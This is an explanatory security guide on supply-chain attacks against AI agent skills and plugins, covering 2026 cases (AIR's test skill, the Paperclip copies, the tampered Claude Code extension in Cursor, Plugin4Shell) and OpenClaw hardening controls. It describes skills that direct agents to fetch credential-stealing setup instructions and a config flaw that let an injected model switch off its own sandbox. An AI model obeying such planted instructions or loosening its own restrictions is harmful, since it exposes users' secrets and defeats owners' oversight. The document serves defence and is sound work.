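Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic form, a program checks that a user may open a file, and someone swaps the file in the fraction of a second before the program opens it. With a skill or plugin, the gap between check and use can last months.

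An extension can change after approval when someone edits a web page it relies on, its author publishes an update, a stranger takes over its source repository, or an attacker tampers with the marketplace that delivers it. Researchers and companies reported a case of each in 2026.

### A web page that changes after the review

In June 2026 AIR, which later reported the TrojanPony campaign, tested this with its own skill. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes the skill, which built a web page after a short interview about the user's brand. It relied on Stitch, a Google design tool, and directed the agent to get the installation instructions from the tool's online documentation. Many legitimate skills for new software do the same, but the address in this one led to a site controlled by AIR instead of Google's.

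The skill's files contained no harmful code for a reviewer to find, and AIR could rewrite the page at any time. Nobody checked who owned the address or whether the page the agents read had changed since the review.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe. AIR then changed the page. The new instructions were harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

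Hoppe confirmed part of this. He found the skill on GitHub, along with the request to add it to a public collection and the review of that request. The file was still there on 23 September, although Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that the skill spread until someone pulled it. Both accounts may be right, since removing a skill from one marketplace does not remove copies elsewhere.

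The figure of about 26,000 agents reached comes from AIR alone. AIR says in its September report, *Plugin4Shell*, that it "seized control" of them, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. An agent that sends an email address has followed a stranger's instructions, but some of these agents might have refused an openly harmful request. AIR also sells products that filter agent extensions, so it benefits from reporting a large number.

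Researchers at Mozilla have since demonstrated the same weakness with a software project. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026), the harmful part arrived only when the agent ran the setup. It wasn't in the repository, so neither a person reading the code nor a scanner could have found it beforehand. The researchers want agents to show users what a command will run, because the text of the command may not reveal it.

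### An author who waits

An attacker who publishes a skill can also leave it harmless until people have installed it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs such a campaign on the skills.sh registry. On 2 July 2026 the attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organisation with a very similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one already had 2,264 installs.

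On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills. An agent that followed it ran a program that collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files still described legitimate work and told the agent to open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who reread only those files could have missed the change.

The registry kept the same listings, so the harmful versions kept the reputation that the harmless ones had built up. Changes to the content did not require a new review. The skills kept appearing on the registry's trending list until Zenity Labs reported them. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours, by 2 August.

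Other people's findings support this account. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and both sent stolen data to the server that the skills used. Amazon's security scanner and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first package in under two hours, and Mańkowski reported the second within an hour. But the skills stayed malicious for three weeks. This suggests that ordinary software package registries now get much closer attention than skill registries.

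An update can also turn an extension malicious much sooner. The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) describes a code editor extension that was harmless when its publisher uploaded it on 31 October 2025. The publisher made it malicious the next day. It had 14,000 downloads by then, though the researcher who found it suspects someone inflated the count.

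### What 1.7 million installs means

TechRadar's figure of 1.7 million downloads refers to the Paperclip skills. The total adds up the install counters of several skills that came from the same repository and often referred to one another. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

The published counts suggest that this inflates the figure about sixfold. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, individual skills repeatedly showed counts near 300,000, and six counts of that size would account for the 1.7 million total. Most likely, people usually installed the six skills as a set and the registry counted each installation six times. The total would then represent fewer than 300,000 installations.

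The number of victims must be lower still. One person may install the same skills on several machines, and an automated system may install a fresh copy for every job. Some people who installed clean copies before 11 July may never have updated them. Others may never have asked their agent to set up Paperclip, so the agent would have had no reason to open the malicious guide.

Removing the skills from the registry also didn't remove them from anyone's computer. TechRadar reports that users have to delete their own copies.

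### A repository with a new owner

A skill can also change because someone other than its author gains control of the repository. An attacker may steal the author's login, or the author may hand the project to someone less trustworthy. A GitHub address contains the owner's account name, so if the owner renames the account, someone else may be able to claim the old name and, with it, the address that other people's software still uses.

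Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Bug Exposed Repositories to Hijacking* describes GitHub's protection against this. If people have copied a repository more than 100 times by the time its owner changes the name, GitHub retires the old address so nobody else can claim it. Researchers found a way around this protection, and GitHub fixed the flaw. But a skill with few users can fall below the threshold, and a marketplace that stores only an address can't detect a new owner.

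AIR reports that takeovers of this general kind affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents. Both figures come from AIR alone, and it isn't clear whether they measure real attacks or only what criminals could have done. Help Net Security describes the work as a takeover that AIR demonstrated, but also says AIR found that the skills had already been hijacked. If criminals hijacked them, many of the 134,000 agents may have run harmful instructions.

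The figures average about 145 agents per skill. Most of the 925 were therefore probably small skills, which few people watch closely.

### A marketplace that delivers the wrong file

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions offered altered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension through the real listing, which carried Anthropic's name. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that the altered software was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time.

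The harmful code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It collected details of the computer and the names of stored credentials, though not their values, and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. A key step needed administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Windows and Mac computers, so the attempt usually failed. Cursor thinks the incident affected at most 5,000 users, which doesn't mean that attackers got into 5,000 computers.

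This is the best-confirmed of the four cases because Cursor acknowledged it within a day and outside researchers analysed the code. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) names two altered versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. It also reports that a separate Microsoft analysis confirmed the attempt at remote access. Anthropic told Microsoft that attackers had not breached its systems, and Microsoft found no malicious copies on its marketplace or on npm.

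The security company Phorion said it had found the altered extension on Open VSX, an independent marketplace that several editors use. In Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that Open VSX was affected and says the altered file was in Cursor's own marketplace.

Sharma also points out that checking the publisher's name doesn't help when the publisher is real. Nothing checked that the file came from Anthropic unaltered. A signature from Anthropic could have shown this if the editor had verified it. Cursor shut down the marketplace, replaced its access keys and rebuilt it, and found no other altered extensions. Uninstalling the extension may not be enough, because the code left behind other programs that keep running.

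### How a pin closes the gap

Pinning is the usual protection against changes after a review. In Git, each saved version of a project, called a commit, has a 40-character hash, which is a checksum of its files and history. When a marketplace approves a plugin, it can pin the reviewed commit by recording its hash in the catalogue next to the plugin's address.

If H is the function that computes the hash and h is the value in the catalogue, the rule for installing a version x is

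install x only if H(x) = h

Comparing an extension's hash with the hash of the approved version lets the agent download the extension from a place it doesn't trust. Someone who takes over the repository can publish anything there, but the new files will have a different hash, and the agent should refuse them. This protection works only if the agent makes the comparison.

A version number is weaker than a hash because it doesn't depend on the files. A tampered marketplace can attach the label "2.1.313" to any files.

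The table applies a correctly checked pin to the four routes.

| What changes | Case in 2026 | Would a working pin stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that the skill relies on | AIR's test skill | No, because the page isn't part of the pinned files |
| The author's own files | Paperclip copies on skills.sh | Yes, until someone approves the new version |
| The owner of the repository | The 925 skills that AIR reported | Yes, until someone approves the new version |
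| The file that the marketplace delivers | Claude Code extension in Cursor | Yes, if the hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't change |

An attacker who controls a marketplace may be able to replace an extension's hash along with its file. A team that keeps its own list of approved hashes avoids this.

### Four agents that didn't check

In September 2026 AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding agents handled pins. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all asked Git for the pinned version of a plugin, but none checked that they had received it.

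The omission mattered because Git accepts names that people choose as well as hashes. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use a misleading name to make the agent fetch different code. The agent then installed that code and reported that it had installed the pinned version. The same basic mistake affected all four, though it worked a little differently in Gemini CLI.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code that makes the agent look up what it actually received and stop if that doesn't match the pin.

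Automatic updates made the flaw more serious. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace approves a new version and changes the pin, each agent fetches it without asking the user. An attacker could therefore wait for the marketplace to approve a harmless update, then deliver different content under the new pin. A user who had chosen a reviewed plugin from a trusted marketplace would have received that content without warning.

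The attacker still needed control of the plugin's repository, and the victim had to have that plugin installed. AIR demonstrated working attacks against all four agents. Its statement that the flaw left "millions of agents vulnerable" refers to how many people use these products, not to actual attacks.

The version of the attack that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot fails for plugins hosted on GitHub because, as AIR acknowledges, GitHub rejects names that look like hashes. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation also describes a pinned Copilot plugin as safe from later changes to its repository.

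AIR replies that the agents also support other hosts, including Bitbucket and companies' own Git servers, which allow such names. A marketplace could accept only plugins stored on GitHub, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support, and it wouldn't protect Gemini CLI. AIR is right that the agent should do the check, because a pin shouldn't depend on which names a hosting company forbids. For a user whose plugins all come from GitHub, though, the risk was much smaller than AIR's headline suggests.

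### Who has fixed it

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four developers in June. None had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier that security software uses to recognise a vulnerability. The best available record is therefore AIR's account, which Digital Matters compared on 27 September with the developers' release pages.

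| Agent | Developer's response | Evidence from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix, but Anthropic confirmed it to AIR |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes names a check on pinned plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching entry in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR that it is retiring the product |

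Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. Help Net Security reports that Antigravity doesn't use the pinning system that the attack bypasses. Switching avoids the flaw but doesn't provide the guarantee that pinning was supposed to give.

OpenClaw isn't among the four agents, but the flaw is still relevant if the team leader pins a plugin there, because a setting labelled "pinned" is only as reliable as the comparison it depends on.

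### Should an agent update itself?

Turning off automatic updates in response to the Cursor incident would also stop fixes from installing automatically. When the security company Wiz found a flaw in six coding assistants, Amazon fixed its own with an automatic update. In ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Amazon says that most customers didn't have to do anything.

Updates to the Claude Code extension have delivered both a security patch and attackers' code. An advisory in GitLab's database describes the patch, from June 2025, and notes that Claude Code updates itself and its editor extensions automatically. Attackers put their code in an update to the same extension sixteen months later.

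Updating by hand only when a developer announces a security problem is unreliable, because developers don't always announce them. Anthropic didn't mention the Plugin4Shell fix in its release notes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* describes a similar case, in which OpenCode's makers fixed a critical flaw on 28 September 2026 without an advisory or a CVE number. Users who waited for an announcement would have heard about it from outside researchers on 19 October, three weeks later.

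The software consultancy Thoughtworks recommends pinning versions, a short review period before new ones go into use, and a faster route for urgent fixes. The recent cases suggest roughly how long this delay should be. Cursor removed the altered extension after about 11 hours, so a one-day delay would have protected people who already had an older version. With a one-week delay, an OpenCode user would still have had the fix on 5 October, two weeks before the researchers published the flaw.

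A delay works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. A one-day delay would have kept out the malicious PyPI packages, but the Paperclip skills stayed malicious for three weeks. A fast route also can't help with a fix that the developer doesn't announce.

The right choice also depends on which software is being updated. A harness handles hostile text and credentials every day, and attackers study its flaws, so the team leader should let it update after a delay of a few days. Her status-report skill needs new versions much less, so she can pin it and review an update when she wants something it adds. This division limits how often she has to review updates, but it isn't perfect, since the extension that attackers altered in October was a coding agent.

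### What a working pin cannot cover

A pin guarantees that the files are the ones someone approved, so it is only as reliable as the review. If the team leader had approved one of the ClawHavoc skills, a pin would have preserved its false prerequisite. A pin also preserves accidental security flaws. After a plugin's author fixes one, everyone who pinned the old version still has the flaw until they pin the new version.

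Moving to a new version calls for another review, and people tend to review updates less carefully than new software. A reviewer can make this easier by reading only the differences between the two versions, but she has to check every changed file, including secondary guides like the one in the Paperclip skills.

The pin does not cover anything the extension fetches while it works, such as the web page in AIR's experiment, a remote server that supplies a tool, or any software package that the skill installs without naming an exact version. For the status-report skill, the team leader could save the charting program's guide in the skill's folder and tell the agent to use that copy, so that the pin would cover the guide too. The copy would gradually go out of date, which is an acceptable drawback for a weekly report but a more serious one for a tool that changes every month.

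A pin also doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave the same way. If the team leader changes the model behind her agent, every hash will still match, but the new model may interpret the skill differently, so she should test the Friday report again.

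## Which controls hold when an extension misbehaves?

If the colleague who reviewed the status-report skill missed an instruction to copy client files to a stranger, the pin keeps that version in place, and the model may well follow the instruction. The damage then depends on which actions the software around the model will carry out.

Each control works at one point in the agent's software and has no effect on actions that don't pass through that point. For example, a tool list can stop a tool call from the model, but it can't stop a plugin's code, which runs without one.

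### What a tool list can block

The harness applies the owner's allow and deny lists before it runs a tool call. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a tool on the deny list stays blocked even if another list allows it. If the allow list has any entries, the harness also blocks every tool that isn't on it. The owner can set these lists for the whole Gateway, for one agent or for one model provider, and nobody can override them from the chat.

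The tool lists match tools by name, and the harness doesn't check what a shell command will do. If the team leader denies the tools for writing and editing files but allows the command tool, the agent can still change a file by running a command. Her skill needs the command tool to run totals.py, so a tool list alone can't make her agent read-only.

OpenClaw's maintainers recommend denying four tools to any agent that handles untrusted content. One reads the Gateway's settings, which may contain secrets. Another schedules jobs, so a job the agent created because of malicious instructions in an email would keep running after the conversation ended. The other two start new agent sessions and send messages to existing ones, which could pass malicious instructions to an agent with more access.

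The tool for sending chat messages may also surprise owners, because by default it lets an agent that someone talks to on Slack post in other conversations, including on other services connected to the Gateway. Owners who have never changed this setting get this default when they upgrade. Any owner can limit the tool to the current conversation, but that doesn't restrict what a shell command sends. The Friday agent doesn't need the tool, because the scheduler posts its report.

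### What the sandbox encloses

OpenClaw's sandbox runs the agent's commands and file tools in a container (usually Docker) with its own view of the computer's files and network. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* gives "off" as the default, so an owner who has never changed the setting normally has no sandbox.

Once she turns it on, the standard container has no network connection, keeps its system files read-only, and stops programs inside it from gaining extra privileges, according to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*. The script totals.py could still add up the figures, but it couldn't send them to an outside server.

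The owner also chooses whether the container has no access to the agent's workspace (the default), read-only access, or full access. Read-only access stops even a shell command from changing AGENTS.md or the sales figures, which the tool list alone couldn't prevent. It doesn't protect learned skills, because OpenClaw keeps them in a different folder, so the team leader should also deny the Skill Workshop tool and turn off background learning.

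Several settings can weaken the sandbox without turning it off:

- In the "non-main" mode, the agent's main session still runs directly on the computer.
- By default, all of an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container, so a bad session on Tuesday could leave a file there for Friday's run.
- If the owner gives the container an extra folder without specifying the access, programs inside can write to it.
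- An option called elevated execution runs commands outside the ordinary sandbox for approved senders.

For a team, an administrator can require a sandbox for everyone with a certain role. Sessions those people create stay sandboxed, elevated execution doesn't work in them, and even an administrator can't exempt a single session. If the sandbox can't start, the Gateway doesn't run the commands.

None of this confines a native plugin. OpenClaw's *Agent sandbox* calls the container "a hard wall" around untrusted sessions, but the Gateway and its plugins are outside the container.

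### Putting the Gateway itself in a container

An owner can limit a plugin by running the whole Gateway in a container, which OpenClaw's *Docker* describes as optional and separate from the tool sandbox. This would make it much harder for a malicious plugin to open the team leader's photos or browser passwords, unless she had shared those folders with the container. The plugin could still use everything the Gateway needs, including the Slack connection, the key for the model provider and the saved conversations.

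Combining the two kinds of container can undo some of the protection. An earlier guide, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, describes a setup in which a Gateway in a container creates its tool sandboxes through the host's Docker socket, a connection for sending commands to Docker. The maintainers warn elsewhere that giving a sandbox this socket effectively gives it control of the host. By the same reasoning, a plugin in the Gateway's container could use the socket to escape the container. The owner can avoid this by running the agent's tools on a separate machine.

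In another arrangement, Docker (2026) runs OpenClaw inside a small virtual machine. A proxy outside the virtual machine handles its internet requests and can block addresses that the owner hasn't approved. The proxy also adds the key to each request to the model provider, so the key never enters the virtual machine. A malicious plugin could still run up a bill while it was active, but it couldn't steal the key and use it later.

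### Addresses and credentials

If an agent needs the internet, its owner has to decide which addresses to permit. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* describes NemoClaw, a version of this control for OpenClaw. Its starting list includes two model providers, GitHub, ClawHub, npm and Telegram. When the agent tries to reach a host that isn't on the list, the software intercepts the request and asks the operator.

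Such a list would have stopped a skill from sending data to an unknown server. It is less useful against an attacker with an account on a permitted service, since GitHub and Telegram both accept material from strangers. The Friday agent does not need to reach either service, so the team leader should remove both from the starting list.

The sandboxed browser is another exception. OpenClaw puts it on a separate network because the Gateway couldn't control the browser otherwise, so an agent with the browser tool can reach websites even when its command container is offline.

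A narrow credential limits the damage after data has got out through an address. If totals.py has to query the sales database, the team leader can ask for a login that can only read weekly totals. A malicious skill could steal that login but couldn't use it to download the client list or change a price. The database enforces this limit, so it also applies to a native plugin, provided the Gateway doesn't hold a more powerful login too.

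### When a person has to approve

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five ways to handle commands that run on the host, outside the sandbox. The strictest blocks them all. In "allowlist" mode, the harness runs commands the owner has listed and silently refuses the rest. In "ask" mode, it sends the rest to a person. In "auto" mode, a second model reviews them first. In "full" mode, the harness runs nearly everything without asking.

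OpenClaw makes it hard to swap a program after someone approves it. The Gateway identifies each program in the command before the review and checks it again just before launch. When the command runs a script, OpenClaw ties the approval to one file and refuses to run the command if it can't identify that file.

An allowlist entry can still be too broad. If the owner lists Python so that the agent can run totals.py, the agent may also be able to run other Python code, including code written directly into the command. OpenClaw can require approval for commands with code written into them, but this setting is off by default.

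Approval also depends on the user still reading each request. Suppose an agent asks her to approve 50 commands a day, and one command in 5,000 is harmful. On average she would approve harmless commands for 100 days before seeing a harmful one, and by then she would probably be clicking without much thought. Shortcuts that reduce the number of requests create other problems. For example, the upload by the altered presentation skill went through on an earlier approval.

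Approving a skill as a whole grants even broader permission. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill ran real ransomware. Once the user approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. That approval was the user's only decision, and she made it when she knew least about what the skill would do.

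OpenClaw's "auto" mode is meant to reduce how often people are asked to approve commands. The reviewing model can approve a single command of low or medium risk, refuse it with a reason, or pass it to a person. On the Gateway, three refusals in a row also bring in a person. The team leader should therefore see fewer requests, and more of them should merit attention. But the reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker may get a harmful command past it by making the command look routine.

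For the Friday job, a sandbox is better than either kind of approval. She can run totals.py in a container with no network access, and nobody has to be at a desk at four o'clock to approve it.

### How the limit on configuration changes moved

An agent that can change the Gateway's settings can remove its own restrictions. Until this spring, OpenClaw's agents could edit the configuration through a tool reserved for the owner's sessions, but they weren't allowed to change settings on a blocklist.

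GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), a vulnerability notice dated 25 April, reports that the guard had missed several important settings, including the sandbox policy, the switches that enable plugins, and the list of MCP servers. A model affected by prompt injection could have turned off its own sandbox, and the change would have lasted. The notice rates the problem as medium because the attack worked only through a tool that ordinary senders couldn't use.

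A second notice about the same guard, rated high, followed on 5 May. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the maintainers had kept the blocklist by hand while the number of settings grew. In version 2026.4.23 they replaced it with an allowlist, so the agent could change only a few prompt and model settings and the rules for when it answers a mention. A new setting was off limits until someone deliberately added it to the list. The notice also states the principle behind the change, that "the model/agent is not a trusted principal".

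In the current version, the tool can't write to the configuration. An agent that wants a lasting change proposes it through a separate tool, and OpenClaw translates the proposal into one of a fixed set of operations. According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, permitted changes go ahead without a prompt in a session with Full Access, but in a restricted session a person has to approve the exact proposal with a card or a formal command. A casual "yes" in the chat doesn't count.

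There is a reasonable case for this, although it looks like a retreat from April's principle. An agent that can run any command on the host could probably edit the configuration file directly, so an approval prompt for changes made the official way would mostly annoy its owner. OpenClaw's maintainers already treat anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator. They also kept one firm limit: a model can't approve an increase in its own permissions.

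The case is weaker when the owner selects Full Access but denies the command and file-editing tools. The maintainers acknowledge that the agent can still make changes that let code run on the host, such as installing a plugin. This gap doesn't arise when OpenClaw infers Full Access from an agent's settings, because it does so only for agents that can already run unrestricted commands on the host.

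The team leader can close the gap with a setting that requires human approval for delegated changes in every mode. Her Friday agent never needs to reconfigure anything, so she could also deny it the tool for proposing changes.

### Stopping a package at installation

OpenClaw doesn't block dangerous code during installation, but an operator can supply a program that does. OpenClaw's *Skills config* describes this install policy, which is off by default. When someone installs or updates a skill or plugin, the Gateway puts the files in a temporary location. It then gives the operator's program the extension's name, source, version and file location, and waits for the program to answer allow, warn or block.

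The program can apply any rule the company chooses. A simple rule might permit only extensions on a list of approved names and hashes, which would let the team pin extensions without depending on the registry. The maintainers' example blocks plugin installs from a local folder.

After a warning, a person at the command line must type the extension's name to continue, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking a button. Automatic installations stay blocked if nobody is there to confirm. This control can be bypassed too, with an option that accepts every warning a command produces.

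The Gateway blocks the installation if the operator's program crashes, returns invalid output or exceeds its time limit, normally ten seconds. Rapid7, a security company, lists a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31 that let a plugin installation continue after its security scan had failed.

The policy covers less than its name suggests. The Gateway doesn't run it at an ordinary start, so it won't catch an extension that was already there. The documented coverage includes skills from ClawHub, Git and local folders, and the extra software that skills need, but not skills an agent writes for itself. If a program with disk access edits totals.py in place, nothing is installed, so the policy doesn't check the edit.

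### Administrator controls in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents face the same problem with an added risk, because a stranger's repository can contain settings as well as instructions. Anthropic prevents a project's settings files from starting Claude Code in auto mode, where a model approves or denies tool calls in place of the user. A hostile project therefore can't remove a developer's approval prompts by turning on auto mode in its settings.

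Some permission prompts still appear in modes meant to avoid them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code always asks before running a command that deletes certain critical folders. Neither a permission rule nor a hook can approve the command for the user, which matters because plugins can contain hooks. An optional setting also makes Claude Code ask before it reads files outside its working folders. This setting covers only commands that Claude Code recognises as reading a file, so an unfamiliar script might not trigger the prompt.

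Permissions can spread further than the user intended when an agent starts subagents. Anthropic warns that in its toolkit for building agents, if the main agent runs without permission checks, all its subagents do too, and a developer can't restrict one of them separately. OpenClaw lets an owner require that a subagent start in a sandbox or not at all.

An administrator can set limits on Codex in a file called requirements.toml. OpenClaw's maintainers say these limits still apply when OpenClaw runs Codex with full access. OpenClaw's "auto" mode normally runs Codex in a sandbox that allows writing only in the workspace, and this mode overrides looser settings the user chose earlier.

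For a company, the Codex arrangement is more useful because it sets a minimum that users of other software built on Codex can't lower. The prompts that remain in Claude Code protect against particular accidents, but whoever is at the keyboard still decides. In both products, a sandbox gives stronger protection than any prompt setting. Docker makes the same distinction for its own agent, describing the agent's restricted mode as an extra layer of defence and "not a security boundary".

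### Why permissions rarely follow the skill

Skills, like native plugins, have no enforced list of permissions. As *Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains, the format lets an author declare what a skill needs, but the harness doesn't have to enforce the declaration. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API, but in Claude Code it runs by default with all of the user's permissions.

ChatGPT's 2023 plugins were stricter than skills. Each plugin came with a list of the operations it could perform, and the model could call nothing else. Writing the list required programming knowledge, and the list couldn't describe a long procedure in ordinary language. Skills removed both obstacles, which helps explain their popularity, but they have no enforceable list of operations.

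Without a declaration, an owner can't easily tell whether a sandbox is too loose or too tight. If status-report fails without network access, it may have been trying to download a chart template or to send the figures away.

OpenClaw's tool lists apply to agents and sessions, not to individual skills. The team leader can come close to per-skill limits by creating a separate agent for the Friday report, giving it only the status-report skill, and restricting its tools and sandbox. By default, agents on one Gateway can message each other and see each other's sessions. She should change both defaults, because otherwise a poisoned instruction could make her general assistant request the figures from the Friday agent.

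Narrow permissions make some tasks fail. The standard sandbox has no network access, so a skill that installs software when it starts won't work there. The older sandbox image lacked Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, so owners had to build a different image for skills that needed it. Working around these limits takes an afternoon for one weekly report, but the owner of a general assistant with forty skills would have to do it often, and many people would turn the sandbox off instead.

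Permissions also can't stop a harmful action that uses only access the skill legitimately needs. For example, a skill that is allowed to post reports can post a false one. This may be why the permission system in *SkillGuard* stopped fewer than half of the context-dependent attacks.

### Which controls cover which path

The table compares the controls across the ways of extending an agent. Chat messages and standing orders share a column because both can affect the world only through the model's tool calls.

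| Control | Chat message or standing order | Skill | Native plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool lists | Limit what the agent can do | The same, and its scripts can't run without the command tool | Hide its tools from the model, but its code still runs |
| Tool sandbox | Confines commands and file tools | Confines its scripts too | No effect |
| Read-only workspace | Stops the agent from editing standing orders | Stops the agent from editing skills in the workspace | No effect |
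| No network in the sandbox | Stops commands from sending data, but not chat messages | The same | No effect |
| Narrow credentials | Limit the harm in each account | The same | The same, for every login the Gateway holds |
| Approval of commands | Covers commands on the host | The same | No effect on its own code |
| Install policy | No effect | Checks installs and updates | Checks installs and updates |
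| Whole Gateway in a container | Protects the rest of the computer | The same | The same, but not what the Gateway holds |
| Logs | Record blocked tools | The same | May miss what its code does |

The last column shows why it makes sense to be much more selective about native plugins than about skills. Four of the nine controls don't affect a plugin's code, and the tool lists affect only whether the model can call it.

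Logs can help someone notice a misbehaving extension sooner, but they don't prevent the misbehavior. When a tool rule removes a tool or the sandbox's tool list blocks a call, the Gateway records which rule was responsible. If the Friday agent suddenly tries to use the messaging tool, the log entry is a good reason to reread the skill. A plugin inside the Gateway could avoid or alter these records, so a team that relies on logs should send a copy to another machine.

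An operator can also record the intended settings in a policy file. OpenClaw's policy file covers settings such as permitted MCP servers, model providers and sandboxing, and a diagnostic command checks the Gateway against it. Operators write the file themselves because one generated from the current settings would permit any that were already wrong.

### The Friday agent with as little access as possible

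The team leader can now give the report its own agent, with a workspace that holds only the report's files. Every session runs in a new sandbox container with no network access. She turns off elevated execution and background learning, and allows only the tools for reading files and running commands. Another program puts the week's figures in the workspace before four o'clock.

| | What the agent needs | What a malicious skill could still do |
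|---|---|---|
| Files | Read-only access to the figures, last week's report and the skill | Put anything from those files into the report |
| Tools | Reading files and running commands, both in the sandbox | Run its own programs there and falsify the totals |
| Addresses | None from the sandbox | Add a link that sends data out when a colleague opens it |
| Credentials | None in the sandbox | Steal nothing from there, since the Gateway keeps the Slack and model keys |

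The instruction to copy client files to a stranger now fails at two points, because the files aren't in the workspace and the container has no network connection. The skill also can't rewrite AGENTS.md, schedule another job or install a plugin.

If the figures have to come straight from the sales database, the agent also needs one address and one login. The malicious script could then read whatever that login permits, so the login should cover only the weekly totals.

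The scheduler still posts whatever the model writes. If the team channel includes people from outside the company, the skill could show them last week's unpublished numbers. Sending the report to the team leader first would let her catch that or a suspicious link. She might not catch a total that leaves out the refunds, because she had allowed every tool call that produced it. A few lines of ordinary code, kept where the agent can't edit them, could add up the same figures and hold the report back if the totals differ.
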